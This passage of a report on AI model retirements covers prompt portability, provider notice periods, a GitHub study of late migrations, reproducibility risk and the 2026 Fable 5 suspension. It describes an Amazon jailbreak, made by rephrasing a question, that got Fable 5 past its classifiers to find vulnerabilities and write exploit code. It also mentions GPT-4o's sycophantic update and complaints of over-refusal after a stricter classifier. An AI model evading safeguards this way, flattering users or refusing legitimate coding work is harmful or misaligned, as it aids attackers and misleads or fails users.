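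Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch between prompts and models to differences in training data, in the feedback developers use in training, and in the labels that mark who is speaking in a conversation. They also found that surrounding software can reduce the loss. When a system divided the programming tasks among four AI agents, including one that debugged the code, replacing GPT-4o with Llama for all four lowered the score only from 92.68% to 87.59%.

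Other experiments give mixed results on whether a prompt works worse on a model it wasn't written for. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving prompts between models that were solving chess puzzles raised accuracy in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five of the seven others worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts among 11 models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

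Verint's experience is the best evidence that a switch can go well, because it involved a real product with 5.3 million chats a month. Casey and colleagues considered 11 replacements for Claude 3 Haiku. On Verint's test questions, they estimated that Claude 4.5 Haiku answered correctly 12.8 percentage points more often than the old model, while Amazon's Nova Micro did so 9.3 points less often. They then tried several rewrites of the prompt for another Amazon model, Nova 2 Lite, but none was clearly better than the existing one.

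Their test sets were small, with 51 of Verint's own questions and 200 public ones in the main comparison. Judging the answers was also difficult, whereas nobody needed a marking tool to check Westland's left-pad. On Verint's questions, one existing marking tool accepted an estimated 69% of the answers that human judges considered wrong. The team wrote a stricter tool, which still accepted about 38%.

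Anthropic recommended Claude 4.5 Haiku as the replacement, and it did best on correctness. But it cost more than the old model and wasn't available in every region Verint served, so Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite for requests that involved files.

Restoring the old model can also cause problems for customers who have adapted to the new one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. Switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgments the old model got right, but switching back lost 21.8% of those the new model got right. A provider that restores an old version would therefore do better to run both for a while, which takes more chips.

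The same researchers found that the prompt affects how many correct results are lost in a switch between models. When they moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, they lost 4.8% of the correct judgments with one prompt and 11.5% with another that took the model through several steps. They suspect that a small change at any one step can alter the final answer. If so, developers with the most elaborate prompts may lose the most correct results when a provider withdraws a model.

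### Versions trained on top of a withdrawn model

Some customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. If the provider withdraws the model they started from, called the base model, they may lose the fine-tuned version as well.

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, shows why. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two much thinner matrices, B and A, and the fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain about 65,500 between them.

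The add-on is small because it records only a correction to W, which makes it useless without W. If the successor's matrices are a different size, BA can't be added to them. Even if the sizes match, the numbers in the new matrices have different functions, so the old correction may not help, or may make the successor worse.

*Cross-LoRA* describes add-ons as tightly coupled to the design of their base model, and proposes a way to convert them for another base without new training data. The method aligns the weights of the two models, so a customer who can't see a closed model's weights can't use it. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. It says that existing methods require costly retraining from scratch for each new base model.

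A company that has used one of those search models to index a million documents usually has to index them all again with the replacement, because the numbers the two models produce aren't comparable.

Fine-tuning can also change all of a model's weights, producing a complete model that no longer needs its base. But on a hosted service, the provider still has to run that model and pay for chips that serve only one customer.

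A customer who modifies a hosted model usually becomes more dependent on its provider, whereas modifying a copy of ordinary code makes a developer more independent. The most useful things for that customer to keep are the training examples and a good set of tests, because the customer can use both with a successor model.

### What changes with open weights

Someone who has downloaded open weights avoids most of these problems, because they can keep using the exact version that their prompts were written for and their add-ons need. The licence determines whether they may pass the weights on, as it did with left-pad. Anyone who didn't download the weights before the original page disappeared has to find another copy.

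The user now pays the running cost. One copy of the made-up model would cost about $210,000 a year to run continuously, and a user with one product can't spread that across thousands of customers as a provider can. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it would fit on one of the assumed chips, for about $26,000 a year. A hosting company can also run an open-weight model for many customers at once, and if that company stops, another can take over.

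## What breaks when a provider retires a model on schedule?

npm protects dependents by blocking some removals. AI providers instead announce most retirements in advance, because customers who can't keep a copy of a hosted model need time to replace it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code to find out whether developers switch in time. Most of those Kim could observe changed models only after the shutdown date.

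### What the providers promise

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It gives at least three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those for coding. Preview models may get much less notice, such as two weeks. OpenAI may retire any of these models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It recently gave 61 days each for Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and 60 for Opus 4.5. It also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, usually a year after release. For Sonnet 4.5 that date was 29 September 2026. Anthropic announced the retirement the next day and shut the model down on 30 November.

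Google publishes an "earliest" shutdown date for each generally available Gemini model and fixes the exact date later, according to Kim. It promises at least two weeks' notice for previews, but on 26 February 2026 it announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, 11 days later. In June it gave 15 days' notice for three video models that it had earlier declared generally available.

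| Provider | Generally available models | Previews | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for image models and specialised variants | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | Stop when their base model stops |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 60 days, if publicly released | No separate rule |
| Google (Gemini API) | An earliest date, then an exact one | 2 weeks | Not on offer since May 2025 |

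OpenAI has also given less notice than usual. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Both look like generally available models, which should have had six months' notice rather than three, and OpenAI's schedule lists no reason for the shorter period. A thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum includes a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice".

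Google's shutdown dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash moved several times. In the forum thread *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a business that used both models and was preparing for a shutdown on 17 June 2026 asked what to move to while the successors were still previews. Google Cloud later changed the date on its own platform to 16 October. On 18 September, Google told users of the Gemini API, its service for developers, that the models were not deprecated and would stay until further notice. Six weeks later it deprecated them, with effect from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Developers who had rushed to meet the June date had not needed to, and those who relied on the September message had 29 days to switch models.

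Customers with fine-tuned models can face a second deadline. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 stop working. Even before then, OpenAI's suggested substitute for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano did not support fine-tuning, according to a forum reply from April 2026, reposted as *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026). Google ended fine-tuning on the Gemini API when it shut down the last model that allowed it. Microsoft says fine-tuned OpenAI models on its Azure cloud retire on a different schedule from their base models.

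The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. A customer with a fine-tuned model asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why one Google page gave a date of 20 October 2026 and another gave none. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. People who build on another company's product may have to rely on that company to pass on the warning. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

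### How Kim counted migrations

Kim searched GitHub for commits, which are saved changes to a project's files, each with a short message from the developer. The searches combined the names of retired models and services with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate". Kim found 22,555 commits made between 2024 and September 2026, in 17,703 repositories, each holding one project's code.

Kim then matched 5,139 of the commits to retirements that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had officially announced. To study timing, Kim used the 3,933 of these that concerned a model or service that had already shut down.

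A keyword search picks up many irrelevant commits, so two graduate researchers in Kim's group read 300 of the matched commits without seeing each other's labels. Their agreement scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on five of the six things they recorded, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They both judged only 62% of the commits to be real migrations away from a retired model. The others updated a list of models, moved a project to the retired model, or just mentioned its name.

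A larger share of the commits found before a shutdown were irrelevant than of those found after it, so a simple count would have made developers look better prepared than they were. To correct for this, Kim used the researchers' labels to estimate the share of real migrations for each provider, before and after shutdown, and weighted the commits by those shares. Suppose a search finds 28 commits before the shutdown and 72 after. If 40% of the early ones and 70% of the late ones are real, about 11 early migrations and 50 late ones remain, and the late share rises from 72% to 82%. The 40% and 70% are made up, but Kim's correction also raised the late share.

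### Late migrations

After this correction, Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. It was only 13% or 14% (Kim gives both figures) for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants that OpenAI closed with a year's notice.

The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Among developers who were late, 9% migrated within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. npm's users noticed the loss of left-pad within minutes, and npm fixed the problem the same afternoon. After a scheduled retirement, each project has to make its own fix, which took many of them months.

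Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. After Kim excluded projects that mainly list or connect to many models, the late share was between 80% and 82% at every level of popularity. Experience didn't seem to help much either. In 85 repositories that went through more than one retirement, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although repeat migrations came sooner after shutdown. That sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

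Kim also found that 94% of migrations changed the program's source code, because developers had written the model's name there instead of in a separate settings file. That makes the change slightly more awkward, but usually not difficult, since the median migration changed the name in only one file.

Kim may be overestimating both figures, because the searches could find only public commits whose messages named the old model. A developer who keeps the model's name in a private server setting can change it on time without making a commit. However, the searches also missed projects that broke and were never repaired.

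### Errors and silent failures

The simplest failure is an error message. On Anthropic's API, a request to a retired model returns error 404, the code for something that can't be found. If the program can't handle the error, the feature stops. Kim quotes a developer whose software found potential contacts, but then "every outreach draft 404'd". Much like what happened to Babel's users in 2016, this hard failure at least makes the problem obvious.

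In a silent failure, the program hides the error and keeps running. Developers often write code that catches an error and returns something harmless, so that one dropped connection doesn't crash the application. When a provider retires the model, every request produces an error, so the program returns only the harmless substitute. One application Kim found for identifying breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Other programs returned nothing, showed an apology in the chat, or switched to a demonstration mode.

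The two researchers found silent failures in 14 of 180 real migrations, or about 8%. The true rate could be higher, since a developer has to notice a silent failure before describing it in a commit message. One developer reported that an analysis feature had been failing silently for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Changing the model name doesn't always fix the problem, because a new model may reject settings that the old one accepted. About 7.5% of commits mentioned changes to such settings. The researchers identified pinning to a dated version as a cause in only 6 of 118 real migrations, although they agreed less often about this than about anything else they recorded.

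A provider can also prevent the error by sending requests for the retired model to another model, called a fallback. Since 1 December 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the newer model's rates. It warns that some old requests may still fail because the two models accept different settings. Others will succeed, and the developer may not realise a different model is answering. Google Cloud, by contrast, says a request to a retired model typically returns a 404 error.

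npm's ban on reusing version numbers exists to prevent this kind of unnoticed substitution. Google's fallback keeps applications running that would otherwise have stopped, which many customers would surely prefer to an outage. But because successors behave differently, the customer may get wrong answers instead of an error. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer who had used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for one task reported that Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90% of the time on the same task. That developer was keeping logs and could see the difference.

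### How much work a switch took

How much code developers had to change depended on what they had built around the model. Kim divided the migrations into four groups.

| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added | Committed after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Lets the model use tools | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
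| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Fine-tuned applications needed the most new code because, as Kim explains, the tuned version doesn't work with a new base model. The figure of 693 lines is uncertain because it comes from only 62 commits found by keyword. When Kim looked only at migrations that the two researchers had confirmed, the median for each of the three more complicated types was between 224 and 411 lines, compared with 7 for applications that only send prompts.

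Tursio and Verint spent their time testing answers and rewriting prompts, and a count of changed lines misses most of that work. Few of the developers in Kim's sample seem to have done much of it: 8% of the matched commits changed prompts, and 4.5% of the messages mentioned a set of tests. A six-line change may therefore mean that the switch was easy or that nobody checked whether it worked. Xu and Wu's results suggest that some of these applications now give worse answers to certain questions without their developers knowing.

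Some developers use an abstraction layer, software that lets a program send requests to several models in the same way. Kim found that only 3% of migrations already had one, and 70% of those were still late. The layer makes it easier to change models, but someone still has to know that a change is due.

Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% moved to a different provider and another 16% added a second provider. Developers who reported a breakage were no more likely to leave their provider. Kim argues that providers would therefore lose few customers by giving longer notice. The same finding means that they also lose few customers by giving short notice, so they have little commercial reason to change it.

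### Does longer notice prevent breakage?

According to Kim, the notice period is the policy most clearly associated with whether applications break. In a statistical model of the OpenAI and Anthropic commits, a notice period about 2.7 times as long reduced the odds that a migration came after shutdown by roughly three quarters. The corrected estimate implies that doubling the notice would cut those odds by about 60%.

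The individual retirements give a less tidy picture. These percentages are from before the correction for irrelevant commits.

| Model or service | Provider | Notice in days | Commits | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 750 | 79% |
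| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL·E 2 and 3 | OpenAI | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | OpenAI | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 217 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | At least 365, but movable | 1,053 | 47% |

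Much of the apparent effect of longer notice comes from the Assistants API. The five OpenAI retirements with 179 to 234 days' notice gave customers about three times as long as the six Anthropic retirements, but 78% of all their commits were still late, compared with 86% for Anthropic. Among the Anthropic models, the one with the longest notice had the highest share of late commits.

There are also few retirements to compare. Across 13 of them, Kim found that longer notice correlated moderately with fewer late migrations (−0.53), but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). A study of thousands of commits can look more conclusive than it is when all the commits result from a few provider decisions.

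The notice period is also hard to separate from the provider, because every Anthropic retirement in the table had less notice than every OpenAI one. Any other difference between the two companies' customers could produce the same pattern. Anthropic's customers also had more warning than the table suggests. In spring 2026, months before the 61-day notice for Opus 4.1 began, Anthropic already listed 5 August as the model's earliest retirement date. It did retire the model that day, yet 84% of the migrations were late.

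The Assistants API is a poor comparison because it was a service, not a model. Developers had to rewrite how their programs sent requests, and Kim acknowledges that such a large job may encourage planning. They also had more than a year's warning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company said in March 2025 that it planned to close the service in 2026.

Kim's 14% may also be too low because of when the study ended. OpenAI closed the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, and Kim's searches ran only into September, which left about a month to observe late migrations. Across all retirements, only 27% of late migrations came within a month. If late migrations from the Assistants API followed the same pattern, the 14% would eventually rise to about 38%. That would still be far better than the result for any Claude model, some of which also have late migrations to come.

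A migration after shutdown doesn't always mean that an application broke. Kim's abstract says these applications had already started to fail, but the two researchers' labels don't support that for all of them. The researchers classed 40% of the real migrations after shutdown as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Some developers may have stopped using the model earlier, or had an application nobody was running. Combining the 40% with the overall estimate of 82% suggests that about a third of all migrations were clearly repairs after a shutdown. This figure is rough because the researchers read equal numbers of commits for each provider and developers don't always mention a failure.

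Gemini 2.0 Flash is a useful test of whether long notice works when the date can move. Google first listed an earliest shutdown date a year after release, then scheduled the shutdown for 31 March 2026, and later moved it to 1 June. From February to July, developers made a fairly steady 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model, with no rush before the deadline. Commits in the week after shutdown were only 1.3 times their earlier level, compared with 25 times after three of Anthropic's shutdowns.

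Kim takes this as a sign that a movable date produces neither a rush before the deadline nor a wave of repairs after it. But Kim can't tell whether Google switched the model off gradually or few of these projects still needed it. The timing of the change is also uncertain, because Kim places it in early March but Google's changelog gives the June date in an entry for 18 February.

When Kim added Google's models to the analysis and counted their earliest retirement dates as a year's notice, the estimated benefit of longer notice shrank. A retirement date that might change seems to help less than a firm one.

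Longer notice helps most when a business's migration is slow. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, so 60 days would barely have been enough. But most of the late developers in Kim's sample had only a few lines to change and could have done it in an afternoon. More time wouldn't have helped those who didn't know about the deadline, and several wrote that they learned of it from a 404 error. Kim suggests that providers put a warning in the model's responses, where the running program could detect it. OpenAI already lets programs look up a model's shutdown date, but the developer has to think to check it.

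### Research that nobody can repeat

A researcher who has finished a study no longer sends requests to the model it used, so they see no errors when the model is retired. The problem appears only when somebody tries to repeat the work.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this could happen in medical research. The team searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for original research published from 2022 to March 2026. A program based on GPT-4o then read 61,077 abstracts and extracted the names of the language models each study used. Two people checked 50 of the results and found an average accuracy of 96.2%.

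Wolfrath and colleagues kept the 50 most common models and looked up when their providers had retired them or planned to. This left 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers, counting one mention for each model a paper used. Nearly 78% were of commercial models whose weights are not public.

In 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years of publication. In 256 mentions, or 2.9%, the provider had already retired the model by the publication date. Peer review and publication can take up much of the time a model is available. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement.

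The 41.6% is already out of date, because Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date and OpenAI has since announced one. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo together account for 5,064 of the mentions, or 57%. OpenAI has scheduled their shutdowns between 23 October 2026 and 14 January 2027. After that, anyone who wants to repeat the work will need another platform that still runs the model, or dedicated access, which OpenAI sometimes sells to customers after a shutdown.

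Wolfrath and colleagues didn't try to repeat any of the studies, so these figures measure only a risk. Retiring a model doesn't make a paper's conclusions wrong, and other researchers can still examine the data and the saved answers. They can also run the same test on a newer model, but if the result differs, they won't know whether the original study was mistaken or the models behave differently. A doctor who wants to know whether GPT-4's advice on a particular illness was as good as a paper reported may have no way to find out.

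The study's results could be off in either direction. Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts, so they may have missed exact version names given later in a paper. They also left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are even harder to repeat because nobody can tell which version was used. They recommend that journals require exact version names, and that researchers use open weights and archive them with the paper when a result has to remain repeatable for a long time.

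Anthropic acknowledges that retirements take away models that researchers need for continuing and comparative studies. But its emails go to customers who are actively using a model, and someone who has finished a paper usually isn't. Wolfrath and colleagues may have this problem themselves. They extracted the model names with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 through Azure, and OpenAI will shut that version down on its own API in January.

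## What happened when hosted models were withdrawn without warning?

Developers could read about a scheduled retirement beforehand, but Anthropic's customers had no warning on 12 June 2026, when the company suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within hours of a US government order. It had released both models three days earlier. OpenAI had already withdrawn models abruptly several times, for its own reasons. The damage depended heavily on how long people had used the model and what they used it for.

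### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

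The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. It barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

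In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling" a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Access was only suspended, though, and Anthropic was already working to restore it.

### What customers encountered

Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 pm, about three and a half hours after it received the order. IsDown's copy of the notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), lists the Claude website and the API as affected and the severity as "minor". People using Claude through Anthropic's own products could still use its other models. A program that requested claude-fable-5 failed unless someone had set up a fallback.

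Customers who used the models through cloud companies lost access too. Amazon Web Services told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models, announced early the next morning that requests for Fable 5 were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a copy of Netlify's notice, shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved after two days. Fable 5 did not return for another 16 days, so anyone who relied on status pages to measure the outage would greatly underestimate it.

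Cosmic, a content platform whose customers also run AI agents on it, used Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback for every Fable 5 request. Its customers' agents had no downtime, according to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. This claim comes from a company advertising its own product, and "no downtime" only means the agents kept answering. Xu and Wu's comparisons of OpenAI models suggest that some answers would have changed. Cosmic told customers they hadn't needed to do anything, so many may never have checked for changes.

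Anthropic also reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the fallback model, 73 minutes after its suspension notice, according to a log kept by IsDown (2026). A rush of users from Fable 5 could have caused the errors. But the log has two similar entries for Opus 4.8 from earlier that week, before anyone had to leave Fable 5, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### The dispute over Amazon's finding

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. Prompted this way, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

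Amazon was an unlikely source of trouble, since it had reportedly invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more (Fortune, 2026). It also sold access to Anthropic's models, so it had to cut off its own cloud customers.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. On the night of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were simple and already known. By 30 June it had tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

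Security specialists made a similar argument in an open letter. One of them, Alex Stamos, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and ask it to find every security bug, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. Stamos thought only the Mythos models could turn findings like Amazon's into fully autonomous attacks.

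*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the finding more starkly, as information about how to conduct a cyberattack. (It also discloses that Andrew Ng, whose company publishes it, sits on Amazon's board.)

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities. If Amazon could get past those safeguards once, someone else might get further, so the government's concern didn't depend entirely on how serious Amazon's example was.

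Anthropic's reply depends on how its safeguards work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for potentially harmful cybersecurity work and block the response if they find any. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, and calls these extra blocks a safety margin. For example, the classifiers might block a request to look for mistakes in a shop's checkout code, as well as a request to combine several exploits into an attack. Someone who gets the first request answered has got past the classifier, but still can't get help with the second. Anthropic says Amazon's technique only got past the safety margin.

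Anthropic has since proposed judging jailbreaks by four things: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because Fortune reported that the researchers only had to rephrase a question.

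Anthropic ran its own tests and had a stake in the result, but the security specialists reached the same conclusion about what other models could do. If they are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used GPT-5.5 that evening. The stronger reason for a suspension was the possibility of a worse jailbreak that nobody had yet found. Anthropic said no tester had found one that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expected that somebody eventually would.

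### The same name with a stricter classifier

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Many of the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, were still waiting for access when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, and to the cloud platforms soon afterwards.

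npm restored the same left-pad 0.0.3 file that Koçulu had removed. Fable 5 also came back under its old name, but with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no figure, so customers couldn't tell from the announcement whether to expect one extra interruption in a thousand requests or one in twenty. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users soon complained that the model had become worse, with more restrictions on coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

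Pinning a model does not stop the provider from changing the classifiers around it, and therefore which requests the model answers. Suppose a developer's program asks claude-fable-5 to repair a login page every night. After 1 July, the classifier might mistake one of those repairs for an attempt to break in, and Opus 4.8 would do the work that night. npm's rule against reusing version numbers would forbid an equivalent change to a package.

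Anthropic had no obvious way to avoid this, though. Had it put the new classifier only on a new model name, anyone who wanted to use Amazon's technique could have kept requesting the old one. Had it retired the old name, every program that used that name would have kept failing until a developer changed it. Keeping the name repaired those programs at once. The tradeoff is that another model may answer, which is reasonable with a clear notice, provided the program is written to check for it.

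The terms for subscribers also changed. Before the suspension, Anthropic had included Fable 5 in paid plans at no extra cost until 22 June. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit until 7 July and charged separately for further use. After complaints, Anthropic extended the included access to 12 July.

### How much damage did the suspension do?

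The best evidence of broken software is Netlify's notice that requests were failing, but it doesn't include the number of failed requests or affected customers. Most of the rest is anecdotal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in both the cybersecurity and tech industries. The Next Web reported that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 for their products had to return to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older Opus models. That is a nuisance, but developers who are still evaluating a model usually have something else in place.

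Security workers described a more serious loss. In an open letter, reported in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, they argued that they use the most capable models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do and to analyse malware quickly. This is in tension with their other argument, that several available models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Fable 5's guardrails were also so strict that security workers had joked about them on launch day. Defenders probably lost much more with Mythos 5, which few of them had, than with Fable 5.

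*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives some figures on where customers went. It tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic, in trillions of tokens | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before the release | About 24 | 19.1% |
| 9–15, release and suspension | 29 | 20.7% |
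| 16–22, suspended | 32 | 17.7% |
| 23–29, suspended | 32 | 17.6% |

The analysis concludes that Anthropic lost customers to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, at a much lower price, and might have taken those customers anyway. The analysis also exaggerates GLM's rise by giving Z.ai's models no share in early June, although its own figures show about 63 billion tokens a day going to the older GLM-5.1, which would be nearly 2% of the total.

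Anthropic's share fell partly because other companies' traffic was growing. Its own traffic on OpenRouter in the last week of June was 5.63 trillion tokens, about 5% less than in the week Fable 5 was released. Even with its best public model suspended, that was more than the 4.6 trillion or so it had handled at the start of the month, in the week before the release. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily, because they can reach rival models through the same service.

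Spending after Fable 5 returned suggests that few businesses relied on it heavily. Ramp, which provides business credit cards, estimates AI model use from its customers' bills. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July, Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of these customers' spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.8. Willison thinks Fable 5's price put customers off. The suspension may also have made some businesses reluctant to build on it, but the billing data doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

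*Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester expected limited direct losses because customers had had only about 72 hours to build Fable 5 into their systems. This is the most convincing explanation for the lack of visible damage. However, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warns that similar government actions could happen again and could harm the company's reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

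### OpenAI's reversals with GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. During and after that period, OpenAI withdrew a version of it once and the whole model twice. Wu (2026) pieced together this history in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

The first withdrawal was a rollback. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. Within days OpenAI replaced it with the previous version. Nobody needed to change a program or choose another model, and few people had had time to get used to the update. A rollback works best when, as here, the fault is recent and a good version is still available. npm's users had the same advantage when the clean releases of axios were still on the registry.

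The second withdrawal went much worse. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. At the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model later that month. The company later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to switch to another model and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so this withdrawal did not affect most of the software that depended on the model, which is the kind of dependent a registry like npm lists. It affected people who talked to the model in ChatGPT.

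Those people didn't get back quite what they had lost. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it could switch to another model partway through when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. So someone who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations might have been talking to a different model.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Users had 15 days' notice, far less than OpenAI normally gives developers.

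Four days later OpenAI also removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias that gave developers the version used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model, but according to Wu it had not offered one by August 2026. The newest dated GPT-4o was from November 2024. A user willing to learn the API could still reach that model, but not the one they had been talking to for the past year, because developers can't pin a version that the provider offers only through an alias.

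### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

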